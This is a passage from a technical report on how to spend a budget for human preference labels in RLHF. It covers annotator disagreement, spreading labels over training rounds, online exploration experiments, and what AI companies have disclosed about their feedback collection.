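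HelpSteer3 used specialists for three of its four kinds of prompt. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, experience as a software engineer for code, and fluency in the language for non-English prompts. Reward models trained on the full dataset scored about 10 points higher than earlier ones on two benchmarks, but HelpSteer3 also did not test cheaper annotators on the same pairs.

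*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) tests a similar choice on classification tasks, using assumed prices for weak and high-quality labels. With one training method and a budget of $17, accuracy was 69% when weak labels cost 1 cent each and 50% when they cost 50 cents. With $4,097, it was 86% at either price, because the best plan no longer used weak labels. Cheap labels were therefore most useful on small budgets. The results might differ for people's preferences, since experts and crowdworkers can disagree without either being wrong.

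### Random error and real disagreement

Suppose 70% of labels on a pair favour response A. Perhaps everyone prefers A but mislabels the pair 30% of the time, in which case a majority vote will usually pick the response everyone prefers. Or perhaps 30% of people consistently prefer B. A majority vote will still usually pick A, but that is the wrong choice for 30% of users, and collecting more labels only makes the developer more confident in it.

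Asking the same person twice can separate these cases, but asking more people can't, because two different people agree 58% of the time in both. If the disagreement comes from slips, people repeat their own verdict 58% of the time, and if it comes from settled tastes, they always do. The three-day retest suggests that slips are common even when people express a strong preference. But it had only ten participants, and some changes may have been from a preference to "about the same".

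Majority votes are harder to justify when people have genuinely different preferences. A developer who wants the reward to reflect the whole population can ask a different, randomly chosen person about each pair and keep every answer. If 70% of people prefer A's style, the reward model will learn that proportion from many similar pairs. Majority votes from small panels distort it. With three annotators per pair, all three choose A 34% of the time, which hides the minority, and a majority chooses B 22% of the time.

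Filtering for agreement can also remove people with unusual but genuine tastes. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives less weight to those who seem unreliable. On MultiPref, it improved on plain DPO, rating most of the 227 annotators as reliable and giving the rest less weight. Some of those given less weight were probably careless, but others may have consistently preferred something that most people didn't, and measuring agreement with the majority can't separate the two groups.

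Keeping the disagreement in the data doesn't guarantee that anyone benefits from it. If the reward model scores A higher, a policy optimised hard against it will give everyone A. Serving the minority requires a further step, such as using separate rewards for different groups, and having several labels per pair helps with this. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), for example, uses the fraction of annotators who prefer each response, whereas most methods use a single winner. With four labels per pair, that fraction can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so a method like this needs either larger panels or a model that can learn from many similar pairs.

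### Dividing a budget between true values and preferences

*Labels or Preferences?*, by Dong, Hou, Wu and Zhang, studies a case where an expensive label reveals a true value and a cheap one reveals only a preference. In one example, two AI models estimate how risky a social media post is. A moderator can quickly choose the better estimate, or investigate the post to find its true risk. The aim is to estimate a statistic about all the posts, not to train a reward model.

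PCAL uses a batch of items with known true values to learn how informative each type of label is. It then uses what it learned to set each new item's chances of getting a true value, a preference or no label. The final estimate combines the true values, the preferences and the free AI estimates.

A simpler version treats all items alike. Let t be the share of items with a true value and s the share with only a preference. Let B be the variation that a preference can explain beyond the AI estimates, and A the variation that only a true value can explain. The variance of the final estimate is then proportional to

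A/t + B/(t + s) + a constant

The first term becomes infinite as t approaches zero, so preferences can't replace true values completely. If a true value costs ρ times as much as a preference, minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives

(t + s)/t = √((ρ − 1) × B/A)

If this is 1 or less, the developer shouldn't buy any preferences. Dong and colleagues state the same condition as a comparison of prices. Preferences are worth buying if ρ is greater than (A + B)/B, which is the information in a true value divided by the information in a preference.

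The gain from buying both preferences and true values can be small. If a preference provides a fifth of the information in a true value, and a true value costs 10 times as much, the best plan is to buy one preference for every two true values. Ignoring the constant, this lowers the variance by 2% compared with buying true values alone. If a true value costs 100 times as much, the best plan is to buy about four preferences per true value, which lowers the variance by 13%.

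In simulations where true values cost 5, 10 or 20 times as much as preferences, PCAL gave narrower 90% confidence intervals than two methods that bought only true values. Its intervals still contained the right answer about 90% of the time. Dong and colleagues also estimated how politeness relates to hedging words like "maybe", using 5,512 online requests that people had scored for politeness and predictions from GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. PCAL again had the narrowest intervals, followed by its simpler version.

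In the politeness test, Dong and colleagues calculated the preferences by checking which AI guess was closer to the human score, rather than asking people, so the preferences added no errors. PCAL also needed 1,000 scored requests to get started, which the simpler methods didn't need and the budget didn't include. It then divided that budget among only 2,000 other requests.

### When a small, deeply labelled set pays for itself

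Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several labels for each item in a small sample before building a large test set, to find unclear instructions and unsuitable annotators. For preference data, having some annotators judge the same pairs twice would also be useful. If 50 annotators each repeat 10 pairs, this uses 5% of a 10,000-label budget and measures how consistent annotators are with themselves to within about 2 percentage points. If they mostly contradict themselves, clearer instructions or more careful annotators could help. If they are consistent but disagree with each other, the developer has to decide whose preferences the model should follow.

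Deep labels can also be used to test new annotators. Each of the roughly 200 people who worked on the original HelpSteer first had to score 35 sample responses. Having five experts agree on the correct scores would take only 175 judgements, but 200 people taking the test produce 7,000 scores, so most of the effort goes into taking the test. That effort is worthwhile if each person then labels a lot of data. HelpSteer3 had more than 6,400 annotators, who contributed an average of about 19 to 32 labels each to the final pairs, so a 35-item test would have been more work than the labelling itself.

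For a reward model's test set, a developer can combine a few deeply labelled pairs with many single labels. Single labels are best for finding out which reward model is better, but they understate how good it is. If each label matches the majority's preference with probability q, a reward model that matches it with probability a will have a measured accuracy of

a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

With q = 0.74, even a perfect reward model would score only 74%, and one that scored 70% would really be right about 92% of the time. We can estimate q from repeated labels on a small set, but the estimate has to be fairly precise, because if q were 0.78 the corrected accuracy would be 86%. The formula also assumes that the reward model and the annotators make independent mistakes. If both favour long answers, the corrected figure will be too high.

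Some test sets instead collect several labels for every pair and leave out pairs where the labellers disagree. *Omni-Reward* (2025) had three people label each item and discarded 15% of instances because the preferences conflicted. This gives cleaner labels but removes the cases that could show how a reward model handles a contested choice.

Developers can also put more effort into some pairs than others. Human annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* needed from 10 seconds to five minutes per pair, so an extra label can take 30 times as long on one pair as on another. In *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024), simulated annotators labelled each image until the answer was clear enough. A budget of 15,000 labels then covered about 50% more images than a standard method, or 23% more when the annotators were less reliable. With preferences, a rule like this also needs a limit on labels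 per pair, so that near-ties don't use up the budget.

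## Experiments on spreading labels over training rounds

A developer with a budget for 20,000 labels can collect them all before training starts, or train on some of them first and collect the rest on responses from the improved model. Researchers call the first approach offline collection. The second can be periodic, where the developer retrains after every few thousand labels, or online, where the developer updates the models after every small batch.

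### How labels go out of date

Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from the responses that annotators saw, so the reward model can become less accurate as training goes on. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and dislike anything beyond that, and the starting model writes answers of 50 to 150 words. Annotators will choose the longer answer in nearly every pair. The policy may end up writing 800-word answers, and more labels on the old responses won't correct it.

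Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse this problem mathematically. Unless the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, the version that best fits the starting model's responses generally won't best fit the current policy's. Even unlimited labels on old responses may therefore not lead to the best policy.

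Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the effect of fresh labels over four rounds. They used a very small policy, Pythia-410M, and simulated the annotator with a 7-billion-parameter reward model that labelled 1,000 pairs per round. When they optimised the policy hard after the first round, its score from the simulated annotator fell below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive under equally hard optimisation, even when the reward model used for training had learned from only the newest 1,000 labels, so the fresher responses must have helped. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. But they didn't try buying all 4,000 labels in the first round, so the experiment doesn't show that four rounds beat one for the same money.

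A developer could also try to make old labels more relevant. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the original labels, but give each pair a weight equal to

(current policy's probability of both responses) / (starting model's probability of both responses)

On a summarization task with Pythia-1B and a reward model as the annotator, three stages of this method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6% without any new labels. But the weights probably contributed little. Raw weights vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. In a separate single-run test, the full method raised the win rate from 59.6% to 71.7%. About two-thirds of that gain appeared when they kept the original reward model and only changed the drift penalty to measure distance from a recent policy instead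 of the starting model. The results therefore don't show that reweighting can replace new labels.

### The same number of labels, bought earlier or later

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, compared offline and periodic label collection on an equal budget. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Open-LLaMA-3B-V2, on prompts from the helpfulness part of the HH dataset and used the reward model UltraRM-13B to label responses. The offline plan used 77,000 labels on responses from an early version of the model. The periodic plan used 25,000 of those labels and collected another 52,000 over three rounds, each time comparing the current policy's responses with the starting model's.

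They also tried a third plan, multi-step RSO, which trains a reward model on the original labels and then uses it to label new responses in several steps. The plan needs no further labels from the annotator.

| Training | Labels from the annotator | Average reward | Win rate against offline DPO, judged by the annotator | Score against offline DPO, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 77,000 at the start | 2.15 | 50% | 50% |
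| Multi-step RSO | 77,000 at the start | 2.59 | 63% | 57% |
| DPO over three rounds | 25,000 at the start, 52,000 later | 2.67 | 67% | 65% |

Spreading labels over three rounds clearly beat offline DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, the three-round policy won 42 of 100 comparisons with the offline policy, lost 13 and tied 45. The setup slightly favored the offline policy, because Xiong and colleagues used the annotator's scores to pick its best checkpoint.

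However, multi-step RSO achieved 85% of the gain in reward without any later labels. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on fresh responses, even when a reward model labels them. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that iterative DPO, which first fits a separate preference model to the existing labels, beat offline DPO on the same dataset. The separate model was also more accurate on generated responses than the DPO policy's implicit rewards.

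It may be reasonable for a developer to run several rounds of policy training for each round of human labelling, but they can't rely on this indefinitely.

### Google DeepMind's online experiment

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested much more frequent updates. Their starting policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through ordinary fine-tuning but not RLHF. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects from creative writing to maths, and used each for one comparison, in batches of 64.

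The annotator was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses, and the experimenters drew the label at random with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula. The same simulated annotator then compared the trained policies with the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts.

They compared four regimes:

- **Offline.** The starting policy writes all the responses. The developer trains a reward model on the labels, then optimises the policy against it.
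- **Periodic.** After every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, the developer trains a new reward model on all the labels so far and a new policy from the original starting point. The latest policy writes the next responses.
- **Online.** The reward model and policy both change after every batch of 64 labels. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the annotator compares two of them at random.
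- **Information-directed exploration.** This works like the online regime, but the annotator gets the pair whose result the reward model is most uncertain about.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched offline training with 200,000.

### How the online algorithm works

Online training has tended to improve a policy for a while and then ruin it. Asghari and colleagues call this "tanking", and they prevent it with a small change to the training signal. For a response Y and an alternative Y′, let p be the reward model's estimate of the chance that the annotator prefers Y. The original update changes the probability of Y in proportion to

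p − ½

Each pair goes through the update in both orders. If p is 0.8, the better response gets a signal of +0.3 and the worse one gets −0.3. The new version adds a small positive number ε, the affirmative nudge:

p − ½ + ε

If ε were 0.05, the signals would be +0.35 and −0.25. The nudge stopped the collapse. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint also helped, but gave worse results. Asghari and colleagues don't explain in detail why the nudge works. A plausible reason is that lowering a response's probability moves probability to other text, some of which may be worse, while raising it favours text the policy already writes.

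To measure uncertainty, they attach 100 pairs of small networks to the reward model. One network in each pair has random weights that never change, and the other learns from the labels. Adding their outputs gives 100 slightly different reward functions. These functions come to agree on the kinds of responses that the labels cover well, while the fixed random networks keep their outputs different elsewhere. The extra networks add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

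The 16 responses to a prompt form 120 possible pairs. The algorithm computes 100 predictions of p for each pair, then picks the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. If half the reward functions predict 90% and the other half 10%, the variance is 0.16. If they all predict 50%, the variance is zero, even though the result is a coin toss.

This avoids the near-identical pairs that closest-to-tie rules can select. One prompt in the paper asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral".

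### Going online or choosing better pairs?

The tenfold saving comes from online updates and pair selection together. Asghari and colleagues credit both with large gains, but show win rates only as curves, without the numbers needed to work out how much of the saving comes from each.

The comparison between the online regime and information-directed exploration is fairly well controlled because both use similar training. The main difference is whether the annotator sees a random pair or the most uncertain one. Information-directed exploration also uses a larger output network for the reward model, but that change didn't help the other regimes.

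Comparing the offline and online regimes shows the effect of label timing less clearly, because the regimes also differ in other ways. The online regime includes the nudge. It also trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, and on a second set of 64 prompts per batch that needs no labels. Offline policy training uses pairs of random responses. Some of the apparent gain from going online could therefore come from making better use of the reward model.

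The periodic regime makes its first update after 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 labels, the most interesting budget, it is still the same as offline collection. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a developer would do with, for example, five rounds of 4,000 labels.

*PILAF* (2025) gives some separate evidence that choosing pairs still helps when the responses are fresh. It compared ways of sampling responses in the second round of iterative DPO, apparently with simulated labels. All the policies started from the same first-round model, and the one trained with PILAF's sampling method reached the others' final reward about halfway through the round.

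The training method may matter too. Melikidze and colleagues found that choosing the pairs with the most uncertain results helped reward models slightly but produced worse DPO policies than random selection. Asghari and colleagues trained the policy through a reward model and found that versions without one were not competitive.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also predict that one million labels with their algorithm would match one billion offline labels. They did not run either experiment. They fitted each regime's win rate after n labels with the curve

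win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where a and b are constants that differ between regimes. Since there were only 200,000 training prompts, the prediction extends the online curve by a factor of five and the offline curve by a factor of 5,000.

Small errors in b greatly change the estimated saving at one million labels. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at one million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at one million labels would be about 230-fold. Under the formula, both methods also eventually win every comparison, but either could level off before that.

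The tenfold result is much stronger evidence, but it depends on the simulated annotator. The same Gemini-based model was used to label the responses and evaluate the policies, so a policy that learned to exploit the model's quirks would appear to improve. The model's labels also follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which human labels don't.

### How fresh the responses need to be

Updating after every 64 labels may be unnecessary. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they refreshed the copy of the model that wrote the responses. The feedback came from an answer checker for maths and from a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, for chat. GPT-4 judged the chat results.

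| Refresh of the response-writing model | Maths accuracy (Math500) | Chat win rate (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 training steps | 58.9% | Unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every 5 steps | Not tested | 78.7% |
| Every step (online) | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Occasional refreshes worked about as well as constant ones, and both did far better than none. But even the occasional refreshes were quite frequent. The chat experiment covered its 1,000 prompts in 32 steps, so refreshing every 10 steps meant a refresh about every 310 prompts. A human annotation project with weekly deliveries would usually collect thousands of labels between refreshes. Lanchantin and colleagues also had automatic feedback on every response, so they didn't test how to spend a limited number of labels.

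### Larger batches early or late

According to batched bandit theory, early rounds should be small because the developer knows least at the start. But a larger first round should produce a better policy, and so better responses to label in later rounds. Yang and colleagues tested this directly in their work on small-margin pairs, apparently the only published experiment to do so for language models.

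They divided 30,000 prompts among three rounds and again used PairRM as the simulated annotator. Their selection rule normally keeps half the prompts for labelling, so the decreasing schedule presumably used 7,500, 5,000 and 2,500 labels. The table shows win rates against GPT-4's responses on AlpacaEval 2.

| Schedule | Prompts per round | Judged by PairRM | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.41% | 13.49% |
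| Constant | 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| Increasing | 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.06% | 12.05% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the decreasing schedule is slightly better than the constant one and much better than the increasing one. The results are far too close to support this conclusion. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so the decreasing schedule's lead over the constant one is about three prompts with GPT-4 as the judge, and the constant schedule scored higher with PairRM. The largest gap, between 13.49% and 12.05%, is about 12 prompts. If each prompt counts as a win or a loss, a score of 13% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, before counting any differences between training runs. Xie and colleagues warned that repeated runs of their experiment could differ by 3 to 4 points.

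The increasing schedule also didn't begin with a small amount of data, because the policy had already trained on 10,000 labelled examples. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a developer starting from nothing should begin with a small batch. A constant schedule is a reasonable default, and it is easier to arrange with a vendor.

### How many rounds are enough

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 often show progress slowing or reversing after two to four rounds. For most methods, Wolf and colleagues saw smaller gains after the third round. In *BideDPO* (2025), an image generator trained on automatic labels improved through round three and got slightly worse in round four. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a model to describe another network's internal activity in words, using up to six rounds of DPO. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds,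 and the descriptions became more repetitive as training went on.

*No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) is especially relevant because its labels came from people, who compared pairs of spoken sentences from a text-to-speech model. Each round used 200 new pairs. The model's Elo rating, a measure of how often listeners preferred it, was 1,097 after the first round, 1,190 after the second and 1,064 after the third. Pronunciation errors continued to fall in the third round, even though listeners preferred the model less.

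One explanation is that later pairs are less informative because both responses are good. If so, a developer should either stop buying labels or choose pairs more carefully, as Yang and colleagues did with their small-margin rule.

But the training procedure can also cause the decline. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) reports that the win rate of ordinary iterative DPO fell from 28.7% in round two to 23.4% in round three. When the reference model was an average of earlier models, the win rate in round three was 31.6%, and with a weighted average it was 38.8%. The speech experiment used the previous round's model as the reference and discarded the labels from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting the policy from its original fine-tuned version each round worked most reliably, since a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model rarely recovered. A drop in round three is therefore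 a reason to check the reference model and bring back old labels before concluding that more labels are useless.

Very frequent rounds can also cause problems. *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models* (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the annotator and varied the amount of data per round. Training was unstable when each round used 5% of the data and worked well at 20%, which gives five rounds. Ackermann and colleagues also got better results when they retrained the reward model less often, probably because part of their training system had to restart each time. The DeepMind algorithm avoids such restarts by adjusting the existing models slightly after each batch.

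*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained models that handle images and got a better average score by dividing the preference data into three parts and training on them in sequence than by using all of it in one stage.

Theory doesn't give a usable number of rounds. One theorem by Xiong and colleagues requires about d log d rounds for a reward with d features, or roughly 870 rounds when d is 128, but their experiment showed a clear benefit with three. Three to five rounds seems like a sensible starting point for most projects, though no experiment has compared the results of dividing a fixed number of human labels into different numbers of rounds.

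### The practical cost of rounds

The first cost is retraining. If a developer divides the labels equally among R rounds and trains a new reward model on all the labels so far in each one, the total amount of training data processed is

(R + 1)/2 × the number of labels

Three rounds require twice as much reward model training as one round, and five rounds require three times as much. The periodic regime in the DeepMind experiment used 200,000 labels over eight rounds, which required about four and a half times as much reward model training as one round, plus training eight policies from the start. Asghari and colleagues say this takes too much computing as the rounds get shorter. Their online algorithm avoids this by updating on each batch of labels as it arrives.

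With human annotators, the online approach could waste a lot of paid time. Suppose 64 people each judge one comparison per batch, taking one minute on average, and the slowest person in each batch takes five. If everyone waits for the slowest, 20,000 labels require about 1,670 paid hours for 333 hours of judging. Judging 200,000 offline comparisons would take 3,333 hours, so using a tenth as many labels would still halve the paid time. A developer could reduce the waiting by giving people new comparisons immediately, using a slightly older policy. Results from Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that a delay of a few hundred prompts would do little harm.

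Each additional round adds a wait while the model is retrained and new responses are sampled. A team that labels 2,500 pairs a week needs eight weeks for 20,000 labels. If retraining and sampling take three days, five rounds add 12 days of waiting and twenty rounds add 57, which roughly doubles the length of the project. During these waits, annotators can label test sets or responses from the previous policy.

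Annotators' standards can also change between rounds. Yang and colleagues mention inconsistency between groups of annotators as one reason for using a simulated annotator. If annotators become stricter about everything, this does little harm, because a comparison records only which response is better. But if new instructions tell them to prefer shorter answers, the pooled data will contain two conflicting standards, and the reward model may learn a compromise that matches neither.

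Collecting labels in rounds also lets a developer find bad instructions before spending the whole budget. To check whether judgments drift between rounds, the developer could repeat some old comparisons in each round without telling the annotators. If people agree with the earlier verdicts less often than they do when comparisons are repeated within a single round, that would suggest drift.

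## What AI companies report about their own feedback collection

AI companies have bought far more human labels than academic experiments have used. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for one family of models in 2023. In their technical reports, the companies describe how they divided the labeling effort but seldom mention any alternatives they tried. Some of their choices also depended more on hiring and delivery dates than on evidence.

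### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,207 training prompts. Customers wrote about 80% of the prompts. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the team used rankings to speed up collection. The rankings produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. These pairs contain as much information as about 130,000 to 400,000 separate comparisons, by the earlier Plackett-Luce calculation.

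OpenAI's reward model overfit when it trained on shuffled pairs because the pairs overlap. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass through the shuffled pairs trains the model on the same text eight times. When OpenAI kept a prompt's pairs together, the model processed each response only once per pass. OpenAI also averaged the penalty over each prompt's pairs, so a prompt with nine responses didn't count six times as much as one with four.

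OpenAI had only one contractor label most pairs, citing cost. Nearly all the effort went into a single round, since most of the responses came from models that hadn't yet been through reinforcement learning. OpenAI also kept another 17,887 ranked prompts for validation, more than a third of the total.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected its labels through live conversations. A crowdworker wrote a message, saw two responses, picked one and continued the conversation. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons. Each turn is a new prompt, but the annotator already knows what came before, so they don't have to read a long context from scratch for each label. The labels may provide overlapping information, since all four turns are usually about the same subject.

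The team collected about 162,000 comparisons in three stages:

- 86,000 on responses from a model without RLHF, split almost evenly between helpfulness and attempts to provoke harmful answers.
- 54,000 on responses that an early reward model had picked, usually from 16 candidates.
- 22,000 on responses from RLHF models, which the team updated roughly weekly for about five weeks.

Anthropic put very little effort into checking labels. About 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the early data, and the team decided whom to keep based on the quality of their writing rather than their labelling. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The team hoped, but had not shown, that varied data from many conversations would give as good a return as a smaller, carefully checked dataset.

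### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta's annotators also wrote their own prompts and chose between two responses. *Llama 2* (2023) gives prompt diversity as the main reason for using pairs, which puts Meta on the side of fewer responses per prompt in the dispute over that number. The team left other formats for future work. To make the two responses differ, it sampled them from two versions of the model and varied the temperature. Annotators also rated how strongly they preferred their choice, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure".

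A rough calculation suggests pairs were a reasonable choice for Llama 2. The average prompt had 31 tokens and the average response 234. If people type 30 words a minute and read 250, writing the prompt took about 47 seconds and reading both responses about 84. In the worked example of nested sampling, a new prompt also used about half as much of the budget as a comparison, and one comparison per prompt was only 8% worse than the best plan. However, the variances for Llama 2 could be quite different from those in the example.

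Meta received the labels in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. The first seven batches contained 20% of the total. The batches grew because Meta was taking on more annotators, who also got faster with practice. At the reading and typing speeds above, the first batch needed fewer than four full-time annotators and the last needed more than 240. Under batched bandit theory, early rounds should also be small, but Meta wasn't following that theory.

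Meta stopped buying human-written example responses after 27,540, because a check of 180 examples showed that the model's own responses were often as good. It then put more of its annotation effort into comparisons.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds with a similar design. Annotators compared responses from two models and graded their preference on four levels. They could then improve the winner by editing it or telling the model what to change. An edited response ranked above the original winner, so one task could give three ranked responses. Meta trained its reward model on labels from every round, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO, to keep the data close to the current policy.

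Before training, Meta discarded pairs whose winner was only "slightly" or "marginally" better. Anthropic had also dropped the weakest preferences. Both companies could identify these pairs only after annotators had read the responses. Such pairs teach a reward model little. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model matched annotators' choices on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs, but only 54.7% of pairs in the lowest grade, which is barely better than guessing. Near ties also became much more common over Meta's 14 batches of annotations, so a company that discards them pays more for each useful label as its models improve.

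### Reports from 2025 and 2026

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a system that uses human preferences for only some prompts. A reward model trained on human labels scores responses to general requests, with or without images. For maths and for science questions with images, a program checks the answer instead. In describing its RLHF method, Apple mentions a "large volume" of preference data but gives no number. Apple reports that human graders disagreed on about 20–30% of a random sample, mostly on prompts that were subjective, difficult or obscure.

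*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators' preferences remained the main reward, even though the product had millions of users whose behaviour cost nothing to record. The team tried to predict five kinds of user behaviour, but these signals were noisy even after heavy filtering. The team ended up using only two of them, whether someone continued the conversation and whether they reacted with a thumbs-up, to help choose examples for fine-tuning.

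Meta put most of its selection effort for the characters into prompts. Nie and colleagues removed near-duplicates from user conversations, limited any one character to 3% of them and kept the share of first messages at 10% or more. They also filtered out pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, to keep the reward model from scoring style as quality. Du and colleagues' design for biased AI judges has a similar aim.

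NVIDIA chose to collect more labels per pair for HelpSteer3, with three to five on each. Wang and colleagues took the responses from 17 models popular in August 2024, so the labels weren't on-policy for any model NVIDIA was training.

The table puts these plans side by side. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Project | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Labels per pair | Rounds | Total comparisons | Agreement |
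|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | 33,207 for training | 4–9, ranked | Mostly 1 | Mostly 1 | 200,000–1.2 million, from rankings | 73% between annotators |
| Helpful and harmless assistant (Anthropic, 2022) | One per comparison | 2 | Apparently 1 | 2 stages, then about 5 weekly updates | About 162,000 | 63% between researchers and crowdworkers |
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | One per comparison | 2 | Apparently 1 | 14 batches, 5 RLHF versions | 1,418,091 | – |
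| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | – | 2, sometimes with an edited third | Apparently 1 | 6 | – | – |
| Apple Intelligence (2025) | – | – | – | – | "Large volume" | 70–80% between graders |
| HelpSteer3 (NVIDIA, 2025) | – | 2 | 3–5, of which 3 kept | 1 | 40,476 | Kappa of 0.89 after filtering |
| AI characters (Meta, 2026) | – | Usually 2 | 3 in one experiment | 15 model versions | – | – |

The agreement figures aren't directly comparable, because the companies compared different people on different prompts, and NVIDIA removed outlying labels first. The plans have a lot in common. After InstructGPT, companies mostly showed annotators two responses, and only NVIDIA regularly paid for several labels per pair. Several teams may have independently found this to be the best plan, but they could just as easily have copied each other's interfaces or chosen two responses because they fit well on a screen.

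### Where companies stopped using human comparisons

As early as 2022, Anthropic used AI feedback to train its models to be harmless, while keeping human labels for helpfulness (*Constitutional AI*).

About 82% of the human comparisons for Llama 3 were on general English prompts, 7% were on coding, and 6% were on reasoning and tools. Running code is a cheaper way to get feedback on it than asking people. Meta generated about a million coding dialogues in which the model received error messages and test results and corrected its own mistakes. For very long documents, Meta used mostly AI-generated examples because reading such documents was too tedious and slow for people.

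The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used AI labels for all kinds of prompts in *Tulu 3*. GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The team averaged the ratings and paired the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

Some labels combine human and AI judgment. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* could use search engines and leading AI models to check whether a response was correct. They still read the responses, but the AI models' verdicts saved them a lot of time. The team prioritized objective, uncontroversial preferences and discarded pairs if the annotator couldn't determine a winner. Labels produced this way are probably more accurate on factual questions but less independent of the AI models' biases.

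Companies have also become less open about how much feedback they collect. Meta listed the number of comparisons in every batch for Llama 2, but for Llama 3 it gave only percentages and average lengths. Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows what share of the labels used for the latest models comes from humans and what share from AI. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

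### Contracts and delivery schedules

In the six-week contracts that Lambert describes, the buyer and the data vendor first agree on detailed instructions. The first weeks of deliveries are for calibration, and buyers expect to discard a larger share of these early batches because of quality problems. That is a practical reason to keep the first batches small, regardless of the batch sizes derived from bandit theory. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model.

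The $500,000 that Lambert gives for a smaller contract could buy very different numbers of labels:

| Price per comparison | Comparisons for $500,000 |
|---|---|
| 30 cents (crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm) | 1.7 million |
| 70 cents (upper estimate in *Skywork-Reward-V2*) | 710,000 |
| $4 (lawyers at $125 an hour in JudgmentBench) | 125,000 |
| $32 (lawyers at $1,000 an hour in JudgmentBench) | 16,000 |

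These prices leave out the vendor's margin, and the cheaper ones are for short tasks with ready-made prompts. Llama 2's annotators wrote their own prompts and held conversations of about four turns, so Meta probably paid much more than 30 cents. By the same estimates of reading and typing speed, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons took about 52,000 hours, not counting time spent thinking.

Contracts make it hard for developers to change their labelling schedules. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and buyers have to book maths or coding annotators weeks in advance. A developer that learns a much better model will be ready next month can't easily postpone the labelling. If training goes badly, the vendor keeps delivering labels, and in the last weeks these may be for responses from a model the developer no longer trusts.

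New buyers also struggle to get data quickly, because vendors favour large budgets and well-known names. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on human data they never used in a final model. An experiment that counts only the labels used in training therefore understates what those labels cost.

### Comparisons that companies ran themselves

A few reports include tests of alternatives. Anthropic ran one of the most useful, because real people supplied both the labels and the final judgements. It trained two 52-billion-parameter models with identical settings on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One model's comparisons all came from the first stage of collection, and the other's came in equal parts from all three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. Google DeepMind's much larger exploration experiment used a simulated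 annotator throughout instead of people.

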